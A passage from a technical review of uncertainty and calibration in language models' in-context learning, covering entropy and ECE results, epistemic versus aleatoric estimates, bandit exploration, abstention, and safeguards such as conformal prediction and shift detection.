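| 14B, AG News | 2 to 256 | 0.148 to 0.065 | 0.057 to 0.026 | 0.091 to 0.039 |
| 32B, AG News | 2 to 128 | 0.220 to 0.049 | 0.151 to 0.018 | 0.069 to 0.030 |
| 14B, five-object puzzles | 1 to 240 | 0.345 to 0.245 | 0.229 to 0.124 | 0.116 to 0.121 |
| 32B, five-object puzzles | 1 to 120 | 0.353 to 0.202 | 0.121 to 0.082 | 0.232 to 0.120 |

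In the second and third rows, most of the fall comes from the average within a prompt, and in the other two it comes from the disagreement between prompts.

Repeating examples gives better evidence that they carry information. Wang and colleagues filled long prompts with copies of the same 4 or 10 examples, and Llama's average entropy didn't fall as it did with distinct examples. In a smaller test by Zhang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B reached 95% accuracy on SST-2 with eight distinct examples and 82% with one example repeated eight times. Both prompts have the same format, so something else must explain the difference, although the repeated example shows only one of the two labels.

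Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models and propose that examples widen the gap between the score of the right option and the scores of the others. The average gap widened for Llama on the three-object puzzles, from 0.51 with 4 examples to 0.77 with 240. But on CommonsenseQA it shrank from 2.86 to 2.53 between 4 and 128 examples, while the highest score rose from 25.0 to 28.0. Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so a higher top score doesn't by itself make the model more certain about which option is right. It may make the option letters more likely than other tokens, which would again be an effect of format.

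### Testing doubt with a single answer

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model reacts differently to a suggested answer when it lacks knowledge than when the outcome is random. Their examples are "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right continuation, and "Vänern is", which has many. The latent θ here is a fact rather than a task, but the reasoning is the same as for an auxiliary query.

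They first trained a transformer with about 100 million parameters on artificial questions with one-bit answers. The first bit of each question indicated its type. Questions of one type had a fixed answer, chosen at random, while questions of the other type had a new random answer each time. Training prompts sometimes contained the same question twice, so the network could learn when copying an earlier answer would help.

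In the examples Ahdritz and colleagues show, the trained network gave the two answers about equal probability, whether the question had a fixed answer or a random one. They then put the question and one answer at the start of the prompt. The network moved towards the answer it had been given, whether or not it was correct, when the question had a fixed answer, but its prediction stayed the same when the answer was random. One example was enough to separate two states that had looked identical in the output probabilities, as with the fair coin and the coin from the mixed bag.

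Real text isn't labeled with the kind of uncertainty involved, so the test on LLaMA-7B used a larger LLaMA model as a stand-in for the truth. It covered tokens in new Wikipedia articles where the small model was uncertain. The small model's uncertainty was classed as epistemic if the large model was nearly certain, and as aleatoric if the large model was about equally uncertain. For each of the small model's most probable next tokens, the method put a copy of the passage, followed by that token, in front of the original passage and measured the new entropy. The score was the lowest of these entropies.

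This score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Within the narrow bands tested, the small model's original entropy had an AUC of 0.52 to 0.56. With LLaMA-30B as the small model, the method's AUC was 0.61. On Pythia, another family of open models, the method did no better than the original entropy.

The effect is real but easily weakened. Without a new-document marker between the two copies, the AUC dropped from 0.68 to 0.56. With random tokens inserted instead of plausible ones, it was still 0.61, so part of the score must reflect a general tendency to copy. The labels are also imperfect. One passage breaks off partway through the population of a district in Yemen. The large model was uncertain about the next digit, so the uncertainty was labeled aleatoric, although someone could look up the number.

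Later work extends the idea to whole answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues discuss a measure by Du and colleagues (2024), who ask a model about a person or place with and without added context and record how far the context lowers the entropy of the answer. A large fall suggests the model's own knowledge is shaky. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) samples 15 answers to each question with no context, correct context and incorrect context. Including incorrect context matters because in the artificial test a wrong answer influenced the network as readily as a right one.

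Copying also complicates these tests, because an answer may gain probability through repetition alone. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) found that when a prompt leads a model to repeat a sequence, the model's confidence can start low and grow with each repetition.

### Calibration with up to eight examples

Lower uncertainty is an improvement only if the answers are accurate enough to justify it. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average, in either direction.

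Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities for LLaMA-30B with zero to eight examples. The CB task is to judge whether a passage supports a statement. For CommonsenseQA, the model wrote an explanation before answering.

| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, accuracy | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| AG News, ECE | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
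| SST-2, accuracy | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SST-2, ECE | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| CB, accuracy | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CB, ECE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| CommonsenseQA, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA, ECE | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

They summarize the pattern as calibration getting worse before it gets better. SST-2 and CB fit this pattern, though CB ended well above where it started. On AG News, calibration improved immediately and then stayed level, and average confidence tracked accuracy closely, at 0.82 with one example and 0.87 with eight. On CommonsenseQA, calibration worsened and never recovered.

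A rise in ECE can come from underconfidence as well as overconfidence. With one example on SST-2, the model was 93% accurate, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 7 points. The ECE of 16 points must therefore include some underconfidence, and may consist mostly of it. The first example seems to have raised the model's accuracy more than its confidence.

On CommonsenseQA, the model was overconfident. With four examples, nearly all of its answers had a confidence above 0.8, but only 64% were right. As Zhang and colleagues added examples, the model gave more of its wrong answers with high confidence. Its low ECE with no examples isn't impressive, since it was right only 36% of the time.

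### Calibration with more examples

Wang and colleagues tested how well their uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones on long prompts. For Llama on AG News, the AUC rose from 0.69 with one example to 0.84 with 128. Such scores are useful for deciding which answers to check first, but the AUC doesn't measure calibration, because halving the model's uncertainty on every question would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged.

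Their figures for the Qwen2.5 models do allow a rough test of calibration. For any set of probabilities, entropy in nats is at least 1.39 times the probability that the top answer is wrong. A calibrated model's error rate can therefore be no higher than its average entropy divided by 1.39.

| Model and task | Examples | Highest error rate if calibrated | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, AG News | 2 | 10.7% | 12.4% |
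| 14B, AG News | 256 | 4.7% | 9.5% |
| 32B, AG News | 2 | 15.9% | 11.1% |
| 32B, AG News | 128 | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| 14B, five-object puzzles | 1 | 24.9% | 37.6% |
| 14B, five-object puzzles | 240 | 17.7% | 27.2% |

On AG News, the 32B model's confidence grew faster than its accuracy. With two examples, its entropy was compatible with good calibration. By 128 examples, its entropy had fallen by 78% but its errors by only 35%, and its error rate was about twice the highest that a calibrated model with that entropy could have. On the puzzles, the 14B model was overconfident from the start, and its errors fell about as fast as its entropy.

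The calculation uses total entropy and assumes it is in nats. If the entropy is in bits, or if the error rates come from single prompts, the limits are lower and the overconfidence is greater. However, Wang and colleagues computed the probabilities from ten beam-search outputs at a temperature of 0.7, which may have made the models look more certain than they were.

The newest direct measurements cover shorter prompts. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tested four models on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and deciding when to call a tool, mostly with 5 to 15 examples. Accuracy generally rose with more examples, but average ECE improved only slightly. On the tool-calling task, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed level. With randomly chosen examples, average ECE was 26% for Phi-4-mini-instruct, 21% for Gemma-4-E4B and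 10% for Qwen3.5-9B over eight tasks, and 12% for Gemini-2.5-Flash over four. Choosing examples similar to the query lowered all four averages, to between 8% and 18%.

Dhar and colleagues also found that the prompt contains enough information to correct much of the error. As a model reads the examples in order, it predicts each answer before seeing it, so by the time it reaches the query there is a record of which predictions were right. They trained a small separate network to estimate from this record the chance that the final answer is right. The network reduced average ECE to between 4% and 7% on models and tasks it had never seen, and it worked better with more examples. An ideal forecaster would already have used its earlier mistakes to adjust its confidence. These models evidently use the examples to choose better answers but don't make full use of them to estimate how likely those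 answers are to be right.

More examples can also make the answers worse. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random examples with ones retrieved from difficult training problems cut accuracy on a reasoning task from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved examples were much longer. Using few enough of them to make the prompt as short as before brought accuracy back to about 68%. A curve of uncertainty against the number of examples can therefore reflect both the information in the examples and the difficulty of reading a long prompt.

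## Confident answers to unfamiliar queries

More examples can make a predictor more confident in an answer without making the answer more accurate. Suppose the outputs follow x² plus noise with variance 0.01, and the inputs in the prompt are uniform between 0 and 1. The predictor assumes a straight line and learns its slope, intercept and noise level from the examples. With plenty of examples it settles on y = x − 1/6, which is never more than 0.17 from the curve over that range. But at x = 10, the line gives about 9.8, while the right answer is 100.

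| Examples | Line's 95% interval at x = 10 | Line's error | 95% interval if the predictor also allows a squared term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±3.0 | about 90 | ±90 |
| 100 | ±0.85 | about 90 | ±24 |
| 1,000 | ±0.35 | about 90 | ±7.5 |

Neither the epistemic nor the aleatoric uncertainty reflects the error of 90 at x = 10. The line's epistemic variance there falls from about 1.7 to 0.017, at the 1/n rate that would be right if the rule were a line. Epistemic uncertainty measures only doubt among the tasks the predictor allows, and this one allows only lines. The aleatoric estimate settles at 0.0156 instead of 0.01 because the predictor treats the curve's departures from the line as noise. A predictor that also allows a squared term starts out almost completely uncertain about x = 10. Even after 1,000 examples, its interval is about 20 times as wide as the line's, and that much doubt is appropriate.

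*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) separates epistemic uncertainty into doubt from having too little data, error from wrong modeling assumptions, and doubt about queries outside the model's domain. More data of the same kind removes only the first. A wrong assumption can cause a much larger error when the query is far from the data. In the example of the line, it causes an error of at most 0.17 between x = 0 and x = 1, where a user might reasonably ignore it, but an error of 90 at x = 10.

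A language model that can represent parabolas as well as lines may still give the right rule far too little weight. This matters at x = 10, where no examples can correct the model and its answer depends on its prior assumptions about how functions continue. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the choice of model class stops mattering once the class is expressive enough. That is plausible near the examples, because they can correct a flexible model there.

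Young argues that the usual estimators miss epistemic uncertainty that only data from outside the sampled range would remove. One reading at x = 10 would reveal the line's error, but a million more between 0 and 1 would only make the predictor more confident.

### Can the estimate pick out unfamiliar questions?

On number tasks, language models' estimated epistemic uncertainty generally rose as queries moved farther from the examples. Jayasekera and colleagues also tested whether it rises for unfamiliar text questions. They used three collections of yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text: BoolQA (reading comprehension), HotpotQA (Wikipedia questions that take several steps) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 15 examples from one collection, then asked 120 questions, half from the same collection and half from another. They estimated the uncertainty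 for each question with 20 auxiliary queries, which another language model wrote by rephrasing the question.

They scored the uncertainty estimates by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar question gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. An AUC below 0.5, the chance level, means the model tends to be less certain about the familiar questions.

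| Examples from | Unfamiliar questions from | Epistemic | Total | Ensemble's epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA | HotpotQA | 0.600 | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| BoolQA | PubMedQA | 0.395 | 0.570 | 0.619 |
| HotpotQA | BoolQA | 0.780 | 0.712 | 0.659 |
| HotpotQA | PubMedQA | 0.775 | 0.754 | 0.638 |
| PubMedQA | BoolQA | 0.471 | 0.679 | 0.606 |
| PubMedQA | HotpotQA | 0.483 | 0.382 | 0.329 |

Epistemic uncertainty scored higher than total uncertainty in four of the six pairings, which Jayasekera and colleagues present as evidence for separating the two. But three of epistemic uncertainty's six scores are below 0.5. Its average is 0.584, compared with 0.575 for total uncertainty, so a user who relied on it to flag unfamiliar questions would do only slightly better than chance.

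The scores are also less precise than they look. Jayasekera and colleagues report that they varied by at most 0.004 between three runs, which suggests that every run used much the same questions. With only 60 questions of each kind, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. The scores of 0.471 and 0.483 are therefore indistinguishable from chance, 0.395 is about two standard errors below it, and the gap between 0.775 and 0.754 means little.

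A bigger problem is that some collections may be harder than others. If uncertainty depended only on the question, not the examples, swapping the two collections would turn an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, and the average over both directions would be 0.5. This average is therefore a rough measure of how much unfamiliarity itself matters.

| Pair of collections | Epistemic | Total | Ensemble's epistemic |
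|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQA and HotpotQA | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA and PubMedQA | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| BoolQA and PubMedQA | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

On this measure, the epistemic estimate responds to unfamiliarity more than total uncertainty does whenever HotpotQA is involved. The total scores with HotpotQA examples, 0.712 and 0.754, are high mostly because the model was more certain about HotpotQA questions whichever examples it had. But with BoolQA and PubMedQA, the epistemic estimate fails and total uncertainty works better.

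The baseline in the last column is an ensemble, which measured how much the model's predictions disagreed across five different sets of examples. The auxiliary-query method beat it in four of the six pairings, but the ensemble did better in the two that combine BoolQA with PubMedQA. The baseline is fairly weak, because sets of examples drawn from one collection can all produce the same confident answer to a question from another. Its epistemic score averaged 0.533, below the 0.556 average for its total uncertainty.

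High uncertainty may not have been warranted in this test, because every question came with a passage that usually contains the answer, and a model that can read a medical abstract needs no medical examples to say yes or no. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that the collections may not differ enough in meaning. They scored only whether a question was unfamiliar, not whether the answer was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how many confident errors the estimate would detect. The estimate is also a lower bound on the true epistemic uncertainty, and the gap varies between questions, so ranking questions by the estimate can put them in the wrong order.

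### Choosing which button to press

In the bandit test, the epistemic estimate has to direct a search. Jayasekera and colleagues had a language model choose among five buttons for 200 rounds. Each button paid a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, and one button's probability was 0.2 higher than the others'. The prompt listed the earlier choices and rewards. In each round the algorithm picked the button with the highest value of

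predicted reward + α × uncertainty

where α sets how strongly it favors uncertain buttons. The uncertainty was either the epistemic or the total variance. Regret is the average reward lost per round by not pressing the best button, so always pressing a wrong one costs 0.2 and pressing at random costs 0.16.

The following results are for Qwen2.5-14B, with ten runs per setting. A run counts as abandoning the best button if the model never presses that button in the last 100 rounds.

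| Reward probability, best button and others | α | Mean regret, epistemic | Mean regret, total | Worst three runs, epistemic | Worst three runs, total | Runs abandoning the best button, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.087 | 0.100 | 0.147 | 0.196 | 3 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 5 | 0.124 | 0.100 | 0.152 | 0.198 | 7 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 2 | 0.068 | 0.035 (impossible) | 0.149 | 0.198 | 1 |
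| 0.7 and 0.5 | 5 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.140 | 0.199 | 8 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.199 | 3 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 5 | 0.092 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 7 |

In the same tests on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and this model, about 38% of all runs abandoned the best button with total variance, and none did with epistemic variance.

When a reward is either 0 or 1, its total variance is q(1 − q), where q is the predicted chance of a reward. As with the fair coin and the coin from the mixed bag, the same forecast gives the same variance, so a button that has paid off in one of two presses gets the same bonus as one that has paid off in 50 of 100. If the best button's first few presses are unlucky, the algorithm may never return to it. A bonus based on epistemic variance shrinks as a button is pressed more, so neglected buttons eventually get another try.

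Using total variance also favors buttons with noisier rewards. When the best button gives a reward 80% of the time and the others 60%, their variances are 0.16 and 0.24. With α = 5, an algorithm given the exact probabilities would score the best button at 1.6 and the others at 1.8, so it would always choose wrongly. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, every button would score 1.75. The poor results for total variance in those two rows were therefore almost inevitable and reflect the formula more than the language model.

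Total variance had the lower mean regret in 7 of the 18 settings across the three models, including five of the six with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In those six, every button has a variance of 0.24, so noise doesn't make the wrong buttons more likely to be chosen. The largest difference was for Llama-3.1-8B with α = 5, where mean regret was 0.066 for total variance and 0.153 for epistemic variance. With α that high, the epistemic version kept exploring long after it had enough evidence. The total variance version settles on whichever button looks good early, which works well in some runs and fails completely in others.

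One of those seven results, for Qwen2.5-14B with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and α = 2, can't be right. The worst three of its ten runs had an average regret of 0.198, so even if the other seven had no regret, the overall mean would be 0.059, not the reported 0.035. The reported mean, its spread and the median reward all match the Llama-3.1-8B results for that setting, so someone probably copied them into the wrong table. The mean regret of 0.100 for total variance also appears twice for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with the same spread and median reward, although the share of failed runs rises from 3 in 10 to 7 in 10. With ten runs per setting, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 in mean regret could be due to chance, but the contrast in abandoned buttons is much more reliable.

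UCB1 is a fairer comparison. This standard algorithm uses no language model and sets its bonus by counting how often it has pressed each button. Its mean regret was 0.094 at all three reward levels. Epistemic variance had lower regret than this in eight of nine settings with α = 2, but in only two of nine with α = 5. The estimate is good enough to guide exploration when α is tuned, but simply counting examples works nearly as well. The test also includes no distant queries, since the prompt soon contains results for every button.

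### Abstaining

Jayasekera and colleagues also removed the 10% of questions with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. They used two sets of 60 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU, one on computer science and one on moral judgments. On computer science, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3% when they removed questions by total uncertainty, and to 85.2% when they used the aleatoric estimate. On moral judgments, it rose from 68.3% to 70.4% and 72.2%, respectively.

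Ten percent of 60 questions is six. On computer science, filtering by total uncertainty removed five wrong answers and one right one, while filtering by the aleatoric estimate removed six wrong answers. On moral judgments, total uncertainty removed three wrong answers and three right ones, and the aleatoric estimate removed four wrong and two right. The aleatoric estimate's advantage is one question in each set, which is no evidence that it is better.

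When a model can only answer or abstain, the decision should depend on its total uncertainty. Abstaining only when aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty from noise in the task) is high is especially risky for unfamiliar queries, because a model may estimate that the task has little noise while still being very uncertain about the rule.

Chung and colleagues found a larger advantage in a related test, where they used their own aleatoric estimate to detect wrong answers. On LLaMA2-7B, the estimate's AUC was 0.75 for school mathematics problems, compared with 0.55 for total entropy. The scores were 0.90 and 0.87 for word meanings, and nearly equal for AG News. They chose the method's settings by searching over many combinations, which may explain some of the advantage. The test used ordinary queries, so it doesn't show whether the estimate would catch errors on unfamiliar ones.

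### Safeguards from outside the estimate

A model's own uncertainty can miss errors that come from its assumptions, so researchers have developed checks that use other information. These checks are designed to detect different errors.

| Safeguard | What it needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare held-out examples with data the model generates (posterior predictive check) | Labeled examples kept out of the prompt | A task that the model fits badly near the examples | A rule that changes outside their range |
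| Set intervals by past errors (conformal prediction) | Labeled cases from the same source as the query | Intervals that are too narrow on average | Errors peculiar to unfamiliar queries |
| Measure the distance from the examples | Inputs only | A query unlike the examples | Whether the answer is wrong, and any change of rule at familiar inputs |
| Add examples nearer the query | A labeled pool that covers the query | A trend that breaks down near the query | Errors where the pool has nothing nearby |

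### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check computes a p-value, the share of model-generated datasets that fit the model at least as badly as the held-out examples do. A p-value close to zero suggests that the model doesn't suit the task.

Jesson and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with two tasks it does well, SST-2 and AG News, and two on which it barely beats guessing. The hard tasks are deciding whether two medical questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. With 4 to 64 examples in the prompt, the p-value separated the easy tasks from the hard ones better than chance at every threshold they tried. They had similar success with a small transformer trained on polynomials and simple neural networks and tested on much wigglier random curves.

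They compared two versions of the check. One uses the model's predictions directly, takes less compute, and raises fewer false alarms. The other first extends the prompt with generated examples, as described earlier. This version catches more of the tasks that a model can't do, and its p-values also tend to be low when the prompt has too few examples for accurate answers.

The check can still pass a wrong model. In the example with the line, suppose the score is the average log probability of the held-out outputs. The predictor has raised its estimate of the noise variance to 0.0156 to account for the misfit. The held-out outputs have the same average squared error around the line, so by this score they look just like data generated by the predictor, even with more examples. If the noise variance had been fixed at its true value of 0.01, the squared errors would be 56% larger than expected,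 and 50 held-out examples would usually reveal the misfit.

A score that measures curvature is much better at detecting that a straight line doesn't fit, because the outputs lie above the line at both ends of the range and below it in the middle. With 100 examples, the estimated curvature is about seven standard errors from zero, so this score would almost certainly reject the line.

Suppose the true rule is a line up to x = 1 and bends sharply after that. Held-out examples from the same range as the prompt would fit perfectly, whichever score the check used. A posterior predictive check therefore tests the model on a task rather than on a particular query.

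### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bases a model's intervals on its measured errors, regardless of why the model is confident. The user holds back some labeled cases, measures how far the model's prediction misses each one, and makes every new interval wide enough to have covered the desired share of them. With 99 held-back cases and a target of 95%, the interval extends from the prediction by the 95th smallest error on each side.

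Conformal prediction can guarantee that at least 95% of its intervals contain the right answer, even if the model is badly wrong. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the held-back ones and holds only on average over queries. In its test on questions about inventions and landmarks, the standard method reached its target overall, but only an adaptive version came close to that target within each category.

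Conformal prediction works well on familiar queries. *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN on nine problems, aiming for prediction sets that contain the right answer 95% of the time. Sets taken directly from TabPFN's predictive distribution did so 88% to 95% of the time. Four conformal methods came within a percentage point of the target, usually with wider sets. In one problem the average width rose from 0.9 to at least 1.9, which suggests how overconfident the original sets were.

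In the example with the line, conformal prediction gives an even more overconfident interval at x = 10. The predictor's errors for queries between 0 and 1 are nearly all below 0.24, so the conformal interval is 9.8 ± 0.24. This is narrower than the predictor's own interval and still misses the right answer by 90. The conformal guarantee holds for queries between 0 and 1, but it does not apply at x = 10 because that query is not exchangeable with them.

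Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee requires the examples and the query to be exchangeable. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) tested a transformer on linear tasks whose inputs and weights were outside its training range, and coverage held up because the examples and the query had shifted together. The guarantee can therefore hold under task shift and covariate shift, but not under query shift, where only the query's distribution changes.

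Some methods are meant to restore the guarantee by giving more weight to held-back cases that resemble the new queries. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) measures resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. On questions adapted from MMLU, coverage improved most where the ordinary method failed most clearly. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new domain to work out the weights, so it doesn't suit a single surprising query. It also needs some held-back cases that resemble the new domain. If they all lie between 0 and 1, none resembles x = 10, so reweighting them can't restore the guarantee there.

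### Distance from the examples

Measuring distance would flag x = 10, but it would do so just as strongly if the rule were a line and the prediction were perfect. Recent tests on tabular data show how often this matters.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 15 existing ways of detecting shift in TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, another network that predicts from a whole table, using 14 datasets. The shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points in seven of the datasets and did little or no harm in the other seven. They also developed their own method, which briefly retrains the network's final layers to contradict its predictions on new data while still predicting known cases correctly. If the network can easily be retrained this way, the new data probably differ from the old. Their results are averages over the seven datasets of each kind, with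 each detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

| Detector | Raised an alarm on harmful shifts | Stayed silent on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the predictions | 96% | 42% |
| Distance to the nearest known cases | 86% | 14% |
| Mahalanobis distance (adjusts for the spread of the data) | 64% | 13% |
| Retraining method, on TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| Retraining method, on TabPFN | 77% | 47% |

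Distance detected most of the harmful shifts, but it also flagged most of the harmless ones. On an income dataset, the shift made predictions 9.4 points more accurate, yet both distance measures and entropy raised an alarm every time. Nguyen and colleagues prove that no detector of this kind can track harm perfectly, because it measures how the inputs have moved but not where the model makes mistakes. Their own method has the best balance between detections and false alarms, although for these results they chose its learning rate using data they knew had shifted. They report similar average detection with a fixed rate.

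Entropy did surprisingly well for such a simple measure, and better than distance on both counts. This is compatible with the weak results on yes-or-no questions, because Nguyen and colleagues tested batches of 128 queries, and averaging makes small differences easier to detect. If unfamiliar queries raised a score by only 0.3 standard deviations, and the scores were independent and normally distributed, the AUC for single queries would be 0.58, the same as the average for epistemic uncertainty in the question-answering test. For batches of 128, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch 96% of the shifts. An estimate can therefore be good enough to warn a hospital that its patients have changed but nearly useless for deciding whether to trust one diagnosis.

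An input's distance from familiar ones can't show whether the right answer for it has changed. If a bank changes its lending rules, next month's applicants may look just like last month's even though the right answers differ. Nguyen and colleagues exclude such changes from their method's scope because no detector that uses only unlabeled inputs could find them.

Newer networks still need such checks. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine networks, including TabPFN v3, on real data about loans, voting and lead poisoning in children. Average AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift. The networks that did best on familiar data also tended to do best on shifted data, but their performance didn't fall any less. Loza and colleagues measured only how well the networks ranked the outcomes,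 so it's unknown whether confidence fell too.

### Bringing the examples to the query

Retrieval looks for examples closer to the query, whereas the other safeguards warn that the query is distant. If a labeled pool includes inputs between 9 and 11, the same straight-line predictor can use those examples instead, and it will predict about 100.3 at x = 10. The predictor is still wrong to assume a straight line, but a line approximates the curve well over such a short range.

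How much retrieval helps depends on the pool of examples. If all the inputs in the pool lie between 0 and 1, the ones retrieved as nearest to 10 will be just below 1. A line through 100 examples between 0.9 and 1 predicts roughly 18 ± 6. This is slightly closer to the right answer and much less certain, but the interval still misses it by more than 70. A retrieval system therefore needs to check how close the retrieved examples are to the query, or it will present an extrapolation as a local comparison.

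For language models, the best recent evidence comes from Dhar and colleagues, who found better calibration when the examples were similar to the query. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes other methods, which pick the examples that give the lowest entropy for the answer. It describes two drawbacks of these methods, which are that they must run the model once for every candidate and may select examples that are all alike. The objection to Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' similar suggestion is that it favors confidence over accuracy. This objection is more serious for unfamiliar queries, because minimizing entropy would remove the uncertainty signal that a user needs.

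A better approach is to predict whether the answer will be right. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, tried random sets of examples on training questions and recorded which sets led to correct answers. They then trained small models to predict whether a given set would lead to a correct answer on a new question. At test time, their system draws sets until one passes this check. If none passes within a fixed budget, it attaches a warning to the answer. The system improved average accuracy by up to 3.4% over the best earlier learned methods for choosing examples, on five classification datasets with Llama 3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

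The warning is useful because it is based on a record of right and wrong answers rather than on the model's confidence. But the judge is also trained on a set of questions, and a question unlike any of them is as unfamiliar to the judge as to the language model. A judge trained only on inputs between 0 and 1, where the line was right nearly every time, would have little basis for a warning about the query at x = 10.
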